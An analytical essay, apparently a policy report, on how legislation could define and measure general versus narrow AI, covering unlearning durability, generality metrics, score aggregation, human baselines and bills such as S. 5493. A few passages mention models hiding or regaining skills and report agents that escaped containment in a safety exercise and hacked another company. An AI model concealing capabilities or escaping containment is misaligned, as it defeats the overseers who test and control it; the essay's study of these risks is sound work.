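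Lee and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computing because it partly scrambles the old parameters instead of starting afresh. At its strongest setting, it was as durable as perfect filtering and used 60 to 80 percent of the computing. Performance suffered more on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, whose scores on a broad set of exam questions fell by 4.88 percent on average. They suspect they trained it too little, which is plausible, since they used a tiny fraction of the text Google had used.

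This conflicts with the findings on pruning. Pruning is a cheaper way to make a good specialist than training a new network, but it keeps many of the old parameters, where unwanted skills may remain. A new network appears safer, but a developer that only had to satisfy its customers would probably prune.

A distilled specialist may also be less narrow than it looks. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) describes student models that learned from a teacher how to combine facts they already knew. They reached 79 percent accuracy on kinds of combinations they had not been trained on, compared with less than 1 percent for a control group. New facts transferred much less reliably. If this holds for larger models, a specialist could lack most of its teacher's knowledge and still inherit some of its general reasoning.

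### A general model with a piece missing

Most of these experiments remove one or a few subjects and keep everything else. A model that knows nothing about dangerous biology is useful, but it is still a general model. Making a narrow call-centre model would require keeping one subject and removing all the others, and nobody can write a blocklist that covers them all.

Modular training has the same limitation. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with a removable part for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. In models of up to five billion parameters, deleting a part removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that confining biology to chosen parameters gave a better trade-off than filtering, even when some of the training data was mislabeled.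 But in Roland and colleagues' design, a large core that handles everything else always stays on. The developer also keeps the complete model, even if customers receive one with parts missing.

Removing generality itself poses a further difficulty. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small share of the documents. The ability to plan, or to learn an unfamiliar task, probably doesn't come from any particular 8 percent of the internet. Their filtered models could still answer questions about the missing subject when given a passage containing the answer. Similarly, a model with no knowledge of cookery could presumably answer questions about it when given a cookbook.

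Michaud and colleagues leave open whether a general model is mostly a large collection of separate skills or gets its abilities from a single general method. If the skills are separate, a developer should in principle be able to extract one skill without the others. If the abilities come from a single method, an equally capable narrow system may be very hard to build.

### What "easily modified" would have to mean

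Testing a model's present abilities isn't enough, because a model can hide skills or regain them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, two members of Congress, would therefore cover a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. The same wording gives a rule for fine-tuned models such as the one in the household robot. If the parent model were covered, the robot's model would be too only if someone could easily restore the parent's breadth.

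The word "easily" makes the test hard to apply. With enough data and computing power, a developer can turn a network of random numbers into a frontier model, so every network is modifiable in some sense. For two officials to reach the same verdict, the law has to state how much data, money and time the modification may use, and those amounts must be well below what it takes to build a general model from scratch.

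The amount of further training a test allows can decide whether a model passes. Roland and colleagues tested their models with about half a million tokens, which they described as a limited adversary, and expected more training to recover more. On that budget, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model would pass and their only filtered one would fail. With O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens, both would fail. A law would also have to define recovery, because the studies define it differently. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run a hundred steps of further training can almost certainly run many more, which makes a very small budget unrealistic.

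Data matters at least as much as computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would take less than $100 of computing if suitable data is available. O'Brien and colleagues think the data could be the real obstacle, and that obtaining it might take tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time. How easily someone could modify the model may therefore depend on whether they have the data. The scarcity of data makes it harder to restore rare and dangerous knowledge, but text about cookery, French history and Python is free, so a model that has merely been made narrow has much less protection against becoming broad again.

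The law also has to define what counts as a modification. Connecting a model to a search engine changes none of its parameters but gives it access to much of what a filter removed. A budget set in dollars becomes stricter as computing gets cheaper, so a model that was legal when released could become illegal a few years later with no change to the model or the statute.

Even with all this settled, a failing verdict would be more reliable than a passing one. An inspector who restores the missing skills within the budget has proved that the model fails, but failing to restore them shows only that one team's methods didn't work. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own tests, where a different approach might well have recovered more.

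## Choosing a measure of generality

An inspector needs a way to measure breadth, whether the law bans broad models or orders developers to narrow them. Researchers have proposed measures of generality or intelligence ranging from a formula covering every task a computer could pose to a checklist a tester can work through by hand.

### Scoring a system on every possible task

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a single number:

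$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, the system under test, which receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment, μ, is anything that supplies the observations and rewards, such as a game of chess or a guessing game with coins. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in a given environment.

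*K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so a 10-bit environment counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable, because nobody can average evenly over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

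They apply the formula to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue plays chess extremely well, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else, so its total score is very low. A crude program that records how much reward each action earned and usually repeats the best one would score higher. The same reasoning should give the protein-structure model a very low score, so the formula works well for the two plainly narrow systems.

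It's much less clear how a human would score. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is specialised for processing human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. If not, a ban on everything above the human score could cover fairly ordinary software.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical substitute. Testers generate many programs, choosing random bits until each one is complete, and estimate the agent's score from how it does in the environments the programs describe. Short programs turn up more often, so the sampling itself favours simple environments.

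A tester could probably apply this measure to a chatbot by converting the observations and rewards into text, but the test would be strange. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100 bits. A computer needs roughly that much space to store a twelve-letter word. It's hard to see how anything like a billing dispute or a laboratory procedure could be described in so few bits.

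Another problem is that program length depends on the reference machine, the computer that runs the program. Switching machines changes *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

A chess company could design a reference machine on which the single bit 0 means "play chess" and every other program begins with 1. Chess would then carry at least half of the total weight. A perfect chess player would score at least 0.5, and a system that gets no reward at chess could score at most 0.5, whatever else it can do.

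Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped devise, is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent systems. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that attempts to single out a natural machine just move the choice to some other machine.

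A legislature could end the argument over which machine to use by naming one in the statute, since laws often fix arbitrary conventions. Two officials with enough samples would then get nearly the same number. But that number might have little to do with danger, because it would still depend on the preference for simple environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify that preference.

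### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a system with unlimited practice or built-in knowledge can show high skill at any number of tasks and still have little ability to generalise. On this view, a chess engine that plays well after millions of practice games has shown less intelligence than a child who plays decently after fifty games.

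He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks. The definition takes account of the system's priors (what it has built in), its experience, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the task. In outline:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \underset{\text{tasks in scope}}{\text{average}} \; \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

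The chess engine would score badly on this measure, as it should. The 2026 frontier model could get a modest score even though it can do more than anything else on the list of test cases. Its developer trained it on an enormous amount of text, which goes into the denominator whether testers count it as experience or as prior knowledge. A modest score that reflects extensive training would give little reassurance to a legislature that fears what the model can do today.

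However, Chollet's measure could identify an efficient learner that has not yet learned much, which the other measures would miss. OpenCog's developers hoped to build this sort of system. Legg and Hutter raise the same issue when they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The answer depends on whether one cares about present ability or the capacity to gain more, and there is reason for a ban on proto-AGI to cover both.

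Testing for it would be difficult because an inspector would need a full account of the training data to estimate a system's experience. Chollet's formal version also relies on algorithmic information theory, the field that Kolmogorov complexity comes from, so again the exact quantity can't be computed. ARC-AGI, the series of puzzle tests that grew out of his work, avoids some of these problems by using unfamiliar puzzles, but it covers only a small part of what people can do.

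Whoever writes the test must also choose its scope. Chollet accepts that any measure of intelligence depends on a scope of application, and recommends comparing general AI with human intelligence. This recommendation narrows the choice but doesn't give a regulator a list of tasks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a written dialogue about his proposal, raises a more basic doubt about whether intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

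### Separating breadth from strength

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues measure breadth, which they call generality, separately from skill, which they call capability.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider a system fully general if it can do all tasks up to some level of difficulty. They compare two agents that both average 0.625 across six tasks. The first gets some credit on every task, while the second fails two completely. The first agent's results are more even, but the researchers conclude that the second is more general because the tasks it fails are hard and it does consistently well on easy questions of every kind. The first gets every question in one subject wrong, including the easy ones.

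To calculate this, a tester plots the agent's success rate, ψ(*h*), against difficulty, *h*. Capability is the area under the curve. A second quantity, *M*, gives more weight to success on hard questions, and the two together give the spread, *S*:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh \qquad S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}$$

Generality is 1/*S*, where *S* is the spread. Suppose one system solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder. Its capability is 4, *M* is 8 and the spread is zero, so its generality is infinite. Another system solves half the questions at every difficulty up to 8. Its capability is also 4, but *M* is 16 and the spread is 4, so its generality is 0.25.

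A law that used generality alone would ban a simple assistant that can do many easy things but nothing hard, because its generality could be as high as any system's. The law would also have to set a minimum capability, which seems right because the legislature is presumably not worried about a system that is equally weak at everything.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried the measure on 48 people and 12 programs completing series of letters. Two programs that looked for regular numerical steps had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that fitted their method and missed easy ones that didn't. On a different benchmark, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability. So machines can score as less or more general than people, depending on the questions.

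The measure also depends on how testers rate difficulty. In another experiment, 419 programs sorted iris flowers into species. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used two ways to rate how hard each flower was to classify. The most general program was a kind of decision tree under one rating and a support vector machine, a quite different method, under the other. Two officials who chose different ratings would therefore disagree about which program is the most general.

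Several of the same researchers have since worked on a standard way to rate difficulty. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use 18 written rubrics to rate each question's demands on abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of natural science. According to *Scales++* (2025), a language model assigns these ratings, which run from 0 to 5. Testers place AI systems on the same scales, so they can predict that a model at level 2 in quantitative reasoning will probably fail a question that demands level 4.

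The method, called ADeLe, already exists as a battery of 16,108 rated questions taken from 20 benchmarks, described in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the approach can predict performance on new tasks, which ordinary benchmark scores don't do reliably. This is an advance for regulators, who can't test a system on every task it might be given. But the result is a profile of many numbers, and somebody still has to decide which profiles to ban. *Scales++* also doesn't include physical skill in its list of abilities, so the household robot's most important ability would go unmeasured.

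### A grid without a task list

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems in a grid that a lawyer could easily understand. The columns are "narrow", for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. The rows are levels of performance. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, "competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and "superhuman" means better than everyone. Two further levels fall between competent and superhuman.

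Two of the six test cases are easy to place. Morris and colleagues classified AlphaFold, a protein-structure model, and Stockfish, a chess engine, as superhuman narrow AI. They classified the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI and reported that no system had yet reached competent AGI. The household robot is harder to place, because they say physical skill adds to generality but don't require it.

The grid is difficult to apply to the call-centre agent. Morris and colleagues also list leading language models in the narrow column, as competent at certain tasks such as writing short essays. The same model can therefore appear in both columns, depending on which of its tasks one considers. This makes sense for researchers describing an uneven system, but a ban has to put the model in one column or the other.

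To be competent AGI, a system must reach the 50th percentile on "most cognitive tasks", but Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks. They call their own placements approximate and acknowledge that unambiguous classification would need a standard benchmark, which did not exist. A drafter who copied the grid into a statute would still have to write the test for classifying systems.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

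Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do supply a list. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of data on human mental tests and which underlies most modern intelligence tests. They selected ten broad abilities and gave each one a tenth of the total, so that a score of 100 percent means AGI. They published results for two models:

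| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

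Much stronger models have appeared since, but the published scores have not kept up. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still takes its figures for a frontier model from the 2025 table. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied that Huang had given no evidence or definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes Marcus for then arguing from a different list of ten requirements, taken from a bet. A court might not treat the definition as decisive if one of its own co-authors doesn't.

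The chess engine and the protein-structure model would score close to zero. The call-centre agent would probably score badly if tested as sold, because its filters would block most of the questions, and much better if the tester removed them. The household robot would get no credit for handling objects, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical abilities.

The score also depends on judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give examples, and expect people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available. They accept that different people could arrive at different scores. This approach keeps the definition from going out of date, as any fixed set of questions would, but makes it harder to ensure that two competent officials reach the same verdict, as a rigorous test requires.

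### Why human test results may not carry over

Tests of human intelligence rely on the fact that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. Charles Spearman, who discovered this pattern, explained it with a single underlying factor, now known as *g*. Because of this pattern, a psychologist can give somebody a few short tests and make a reasonable guess about abilities the tests didn't cover.

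Machines need not show the same pattern. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for phonetic tasks, which include hearing whether two made-up words rhyme. Almost anyone who can do calculus can do that. People learn to hear, speak and remember long before they learn calculus, whereas a developer can add skills to a machine in any order, or leave some out. A regulator can therefore learn less about a machine from a sample of tasks than about a person.

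The general factor is also a property of a group. It summarises how members differ from one another, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure how general any one member is. If every member could do everything equally well, all of them would be perfectly general, but there would be no differences to explain and so no factor. When the researchers gave 496 people a set of maze puzzles, no single factor explained more than 12.3 percent of the variation in the results, yet some individuals were very general.

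There is no natural group of machines to study. If a regulator compares language models of different sizes from the same company, a strong general factor will probably appear, because larger models tend to be better at most things. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found a high correlation between AI systems' capabilities and the computing used to train them. If the regulator adds chess engines and protein-structure models, the factor will weaken. Neither group is the correct one, so the regulator can't use the factor to show that a list of tasks is the right one.

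### How the tasks and weights decide the score

There is no natural list of the abilities that make up general intelligence, so whoever writes the list has a great deal of control over the result. GPT-5 averages 97 percent on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 35 percent on memory, perception and speed. A legislature could present either figure as the model's level of general intelligence.

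Even with equal weights, the total depends on how the tester divides up the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues divide memory into three abilities, which together carry 30 percent of the total, while reasoning carries 10. If they had counted memory as one ability and weighted the resulting eight abilities equally, GPT-5's total would have been about 65 instead of 57, with the same answers. They acknowledge that their weights are one of many reasonable choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, likewise finds that the theory of human cognition determines which abilities to test, but the tester must choose how to weight and combine them.

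*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but proposes a generality score that gives half of the weight to sensorimotor ability and divides the other half among quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A model with perfect reasoning and no body would score 50 percent, the same as a household robot with 20 percent in reasoning and 80 percent in sensorimotor ability. Hendrycks and colleagues would score the two systems very differently.

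These choices are as much political as scientific. A robot company would want physical skill left out, while a chatbot company would want it to count as much as possible, and each could cite serious researchers in support.

### How the average decides the verdict

Even when everyone accepts the tasks and the weights, they still have to choose how to combine the scores. Suppose System A scores 90 in five abilities and 10 in the other five, and System B scores 50 in all ten. The ban applies to any system with a combined score of 40 or more.

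| Method of combining the scores | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 30 | 50 |
| Harmonic mean | 18 | 50 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 50 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. For the geometric mean, the tester multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, which pulls the result towards the low scores. The harmonic mean does this more strongly. Every rule bans System B, but only the arithmetic mean bans System A.

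Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues against the ordinary average that Hendrycks and colleagues use, because it lets excellence in one ability make up for complete failure in another. He thinks a general system has to be reasonably good at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system could score 90 percent and still be unable to store any new memories, so they report the ten separate scores alongside the total.

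Fourati uses a family of averages that includes all the ones in the table:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The *s* terms are the scores and *n* is the number of scores. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* approaches negative infinity. Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

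In Fourati's calculation, GPT-5 scores 58 by the arithmetic mean (one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues now report), 16 by the geometric mean and 0 by the harmonic mean. On his combined measure, GPT-5 scores 24 and GPT-4 scores 7. He points out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning benchmark, and makes a similar comparison for GPT-4 with another benchmark. These comparisons are weak evidence for the combined measure because they cover only two models, each on a different benchmark.

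The geometric score of 16 is also fragile. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth of a full score. If he had used one hundredth, GPT-5 would have scored about 39. If a developer raised the memory score from 0 to 30 percent, the arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55, which could move the model from clearly legal to clearly banned.

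A stricter score also has opposite effects in research and regulation. Fourati makes a high score harder to get because he wants to prevent people from announcing AGI too early. In a ban, the same strictness would make more systems legal, and developers could evade the ban by leaving out one ability. A model that scored 90 in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would have an arithmetic mean of 81 but a geometric mean of zero.

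Fourati has a good case that System A is less general than System B, but System A may well be the more dangerous of the two if the abilities in which it scores 90 include the ones needed to write malicious software. A drafter who adopts his rule has to be confident that the legislature fears generality, rather than a few very strong abilities combined with weaknesses elsewhere.

### What a rough index can still do

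Despite these disputes, an index with arbitrary details can still rank systems sensibly. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten abilities, so no choice of weights, and none of Fourati's averages, could put GPT-4 ahead. A frontier model will likewise beat a chess engine on any list of tasks that isn't mostly chess. A regulator who only wants to know which systems deserve a closer look doesn't need the precise boundary that Goertzel and Pitt asked for.

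The order becomes doubtful when each system is better at something, as with System A and System B, or when the scores are close. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages the results of ten benchmarks. When version 4.0 came out, GPT-5.2 led with 51, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. These scores are useful to someone choosing a model, but a ban on everything above 50 would have stopped GPT-5.2 and allowed the other two, which scored almost as high. A small change in the benchmarks' weights could have changed which model the ban stopped.

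Artificial Analysis had also just replaced three of the ten benchmarks because the best models had largely mastered them. An index needs such changes to keep distinguishing the leading systems, but each one changes what a given score means. A developer deciding whether to spend a year training a model needs to know that a score of 50 will mean the same thing when the model is finished.

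## Deciding how much progress toward human level is too much

Even if everyone accepted an index, a legislature would still have to choose the score at which a ban begins. Drafters usually choose it by comparison with people, because voters and judges have some idea of what human level means. But a ban on proto-AGI has to begin below human level. The drafter therefore also needs to know what partial progress looks like, and Goertzel and Wigmore thought it might look unimpressive.

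### Why a nearly general system might score badly

Goertzel and Wigmore observed that researchers could name fairly good tests of finished human-level AGI, such as getting through university on the same terms as a human student, but had no comparable tests for a system 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way there. For every proposed test of partial progress, some AGI researchers thought it captured the central problem and others thought a narrow program could pass it, and only years of trying could show who was right.

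Their explanation rests on two hypotheses. The first, which they call cognitive synergy, is that human-level intelligence comes from several parts that work well only together, at least when computing resources are limited. They illustrate it with a system that reaches human level with all ten of its components, is badly impaired with eight, and may hardly be able to do anything with six or seven. They don't claim the real number is ten, or even that a system must have distinct components, but they expect the same steep drop in ability.

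The second, stronger hypothesis is that for any given task, engineers can build something much simpler than six of the ten components that does the task much better than those six would. Goertzel and Wigmore suggest that components are harder to build when they have to cooperate with many others, and that the flexibility this requires makes them more complicated. In their own work on OpenCog, for example, fitting a process into the larger system tended to take more effort than preparing a similar one for use on its own.

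If both hypotheses hold, a narrow system will beat a partial AGI on any test of partial progress. Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that AGI developers needn't worry much about unimpressive intermediate results. For a regulator, though, this is alarming, because a threshold based on test scores would ban narrow systems that score well and allow a partial AGI with eight of its ten components. Its developer could then add the last two and reach human level with almost no warning in the scores.

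Goertzel and Wigmore say they have proved none of this, and the argument has a gap. The second hypothesis concerns one task at a time. In the discussion that followed, Russell Wallace pointed out that a single test is of little use for a system meant to do many things, so a tester should combine many different tasks. A chess program that beats a partial AGI at chess loses to it at nearly everything else, so a developer would need a large bundle of narrow programs to win on a broad set of tasks. Goertzel replied to suggestions of this kind that the weights given to the tasks would then determine which system came out ahead. That's true, but choosing weights is a smaller problem than having a test that can't distinguish the systems at all.

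Another reader, Josh Jordan, proposed the Hutter Prize, a text-compression contest, as a measure that nobody could game. Goertzel expected programmers to make small gains by adjusting existing methods, and he agreed that a humanlike mind connected to a compressor would probably do very well. He suspected that nothing between those two was feasible.

### How scores have risen since 2011

Language models have since provided a fairly direct test of that suspicion, because a program that predicts text well can also compress it well. Predictions improved gradually as developers trained a long series of models, and models still far from human level proved useful for many things.

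Hendrycks and colleagues' published scores of 27 percent for GPT-4 and 57 percent for GPT-5 also count against a steep drop. If the ten-component picture applied to their ten abilities, GPT-4 should hardly have worked, yet it could write essays and programs. GPT-5 couldn't store long-term memories and still got full marks in mathematics. These results don't refute cognitive synergy, because the ten abilities are categories of test question, not parts that engineers assemble.

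The second hypothesis has held for some tasks and failed for others. Chess engines play better chess than chatbots do. In programming, though, the best models are general ones, so the hypothesis does not hold for "any given task".

A regulator can therefore expect a broad set of tests to register partial progress, at least for systems like the language models of the past decade. Assuming that progress will stay gradual is riskier, because cognitive synergy could still hold for the last few components. For example, a model without long-term memory can't learn a job over several months as a new employee does. If a developer added that one missing ability, the model might become far more capable than a ten-point rise on the index would suggest.

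The pace of progress can also change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A regulator who had planned around the earlier rate would have about half as much time as expected.

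### Which people set the standard

"Human level" is also less precise than it sounds. The first press release about the Sanders–Casar bill, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The accompanying summary refers to human cognitive performance, but neither document specifies which humans the systems should be compared with.

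A limit based on human-level skill depends on which humans set the standard. Most adults can't translate a Portuguese contract into English, a professional translator does it well, and a few specialists in legal translation do it better still. If the standard is the median adult, a model needs very little skill to exceed it in most professional fields, because the median adult has no training in them. The chatbots of 2023 could arguably have done so. If the standard is the best specialist in each field, no single person has ever met it across most fields, so a system could do most of the work in an ordinary office and still be legal.

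Researchers tend to choose something in between, but their choices differ. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, who probably doesn't know Portuguese. Morris and colleagues use the 50th percentile of skilled adults, who for this task are people who can already translate.

A small example shows how the choice can reverse a verdict. Suppose a law bans any system that exceeds people in most of five fields, and a model and two groups of people get the following scores out of 100:

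| Field | Model | Median adult | Typical professional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 85 | 5 | 80 |
| Medical diagnosis | 70 | 10 | 75 |
| Programming | 90 | 5 | 70 |
| Running a long project | 60 | 65 | 85 |
| Remembering clients | 20 | 75 | 85 |

The model beats the median adult in three fields and is illegal. It beats the typical professional in two and is legal.

The tester also has to decide how much time people get and which tools they may use. A ten-minute limit favours the model, which can read a long contract in seconds, while a month-long project favours the person, who will remember in the fourth week what went wrong in the first. Choosing the tools is harder because many professionals now work with AI. If the people in the comparison may use the model under test, it can hardly ever outperform them, since they can copy its answers. If they may use last year's models,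 the human standard rises every year, and the ban covers fewer of the systems it is supposed to stop. Excluding AI altogether would keep the standard fixed, but it would be based on a way of working that is becoming less common.

Comparing one copy of a system with one person may also miss what makes the system dangerous. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise in July 2026 and hacked the company Hugging Face. A group of that size can do things that a lone human expert can't, even if no single agent is better than the expert. To cover this case, a law would have to compare groups of agents with groups of people, or treat speed and numbers as part of cognitive performance.

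### What the bills say

Sanders and Casar changed their definition within three weeks. The summary they published on 3 September 2026 covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their new release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill text says most domains or tasks.

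Matching people is enough for AGI, so the original wording, "match or exceed", would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. Changing it to "exceeds" allows a system that is as good as people but no better.

The later wording also demands more breadth. "Most" means more than half, while a court could reasonably find that four domains out of ten were "a broad range". Even "most" depends on what the tester counts. Suppose ten domains contain 1,000 tasks in total, and 600 of them are kinds of writing. A system that excels only at writing exceeds people in most tasks but in just one domain. Because the wording is "domains or tasks", a prosecutor would count tasks to show that the system met the threshold, and the developer would dispute this by counting domains.

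The second part of both versions covers any system capable of disempowering humanity, without comparing it to people. The first summary gives overthrowing "or undermining" the US government as an example, and a chatbot that wrote effective propaganda might arguably undermine it. The later release mentions only overthrowing it. This second part matches the danger more closely than the comparison with people does, but an official can't safely test whether a system meets it.

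The bill, now numbered S. 5493, also sets a much lower threshold, the "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason reports that the bill lists six and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the capacity to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, and "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

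The bill would pause work on "advanced AI", which its section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. According to Stan, the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

Neither the summary of 3 September nor the release of 23 September mentions an exemption for narrow AI. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The chess engine would fall outside both definitions because chess is one domain. The protein-structure model might still be covered, because the precursor rule applies regardless of breadth. If a court decided that the model gave uplift to someone designing a biological weapon, its narrowness would not exempt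 it, even though such models are a likely source of the breakthroughs Casar wants.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a different definition a year earlier, in S. 2938. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it has three parts. The AI can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, and can potentially modify itself to get around human control. Requiring all three would exclude a system that answers any question brilliantly but acts only when asked. Congress Docket, another summary, describes the required performance as "superhuman". The two summaries therefore disagree about whether matching human performance is enough, which is the same point that Sanders and Casar changed.

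The definition of superintelligence matters much less in S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill requires developers of very large systems, identified by training compute, to take part in a federal testing programme. It forbids them to release those systems otherwise and fines violators at least $1 million a day. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and would propose ways to prevent or manage that. An overly broad definition would mostly affect what officials study, whereas in S. 5493 it would determine what people may build, with prison terms for some violations.

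S. 2604, another U.S. Senate bill, is a more direct attempt to separate the two kinds of AI. It defines AGI as AI with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence" in the majority of cognitive tasks, and contrasts this with narrow systems "designed for specific tasks in defined domains". The bill would write the distinction that Goertzel and Pitt asked about into law, but it gives no method for applying it. Almost any general-purpose model might have the "potential" to match people after enough further work, and "designed for" makes narrowness depend on the developer's intent.

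### Whether a 2026 frontier model is already over the line

The wordings give quite different answers for the last of the six test cases:

| Wording | Comparison with people | Breadth required | 2026 frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September | Match or exceed | A broad range of domains or tasks | Very probably banned |
| Sanders–Casar release, 23 September | Exceed | Most domains | Depends on the people and the list of domains |
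| Precursor rule in S. 5493 | None | One listed trait is enough | Probably banned |
| S. 2938 | Match or exceed, by one account | Most domains, plus autonomy and possible self-modification | Possibly superintelligence, but not banned on that ground |

If Nvidia's chief executive was right that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the first wording would have banned Astra, because it covered systems that merely matched people. It might also have banned the year-older GPT-5. On the index of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and nine points out of ten for general knowledge, which a prosecutor could call a broad range.

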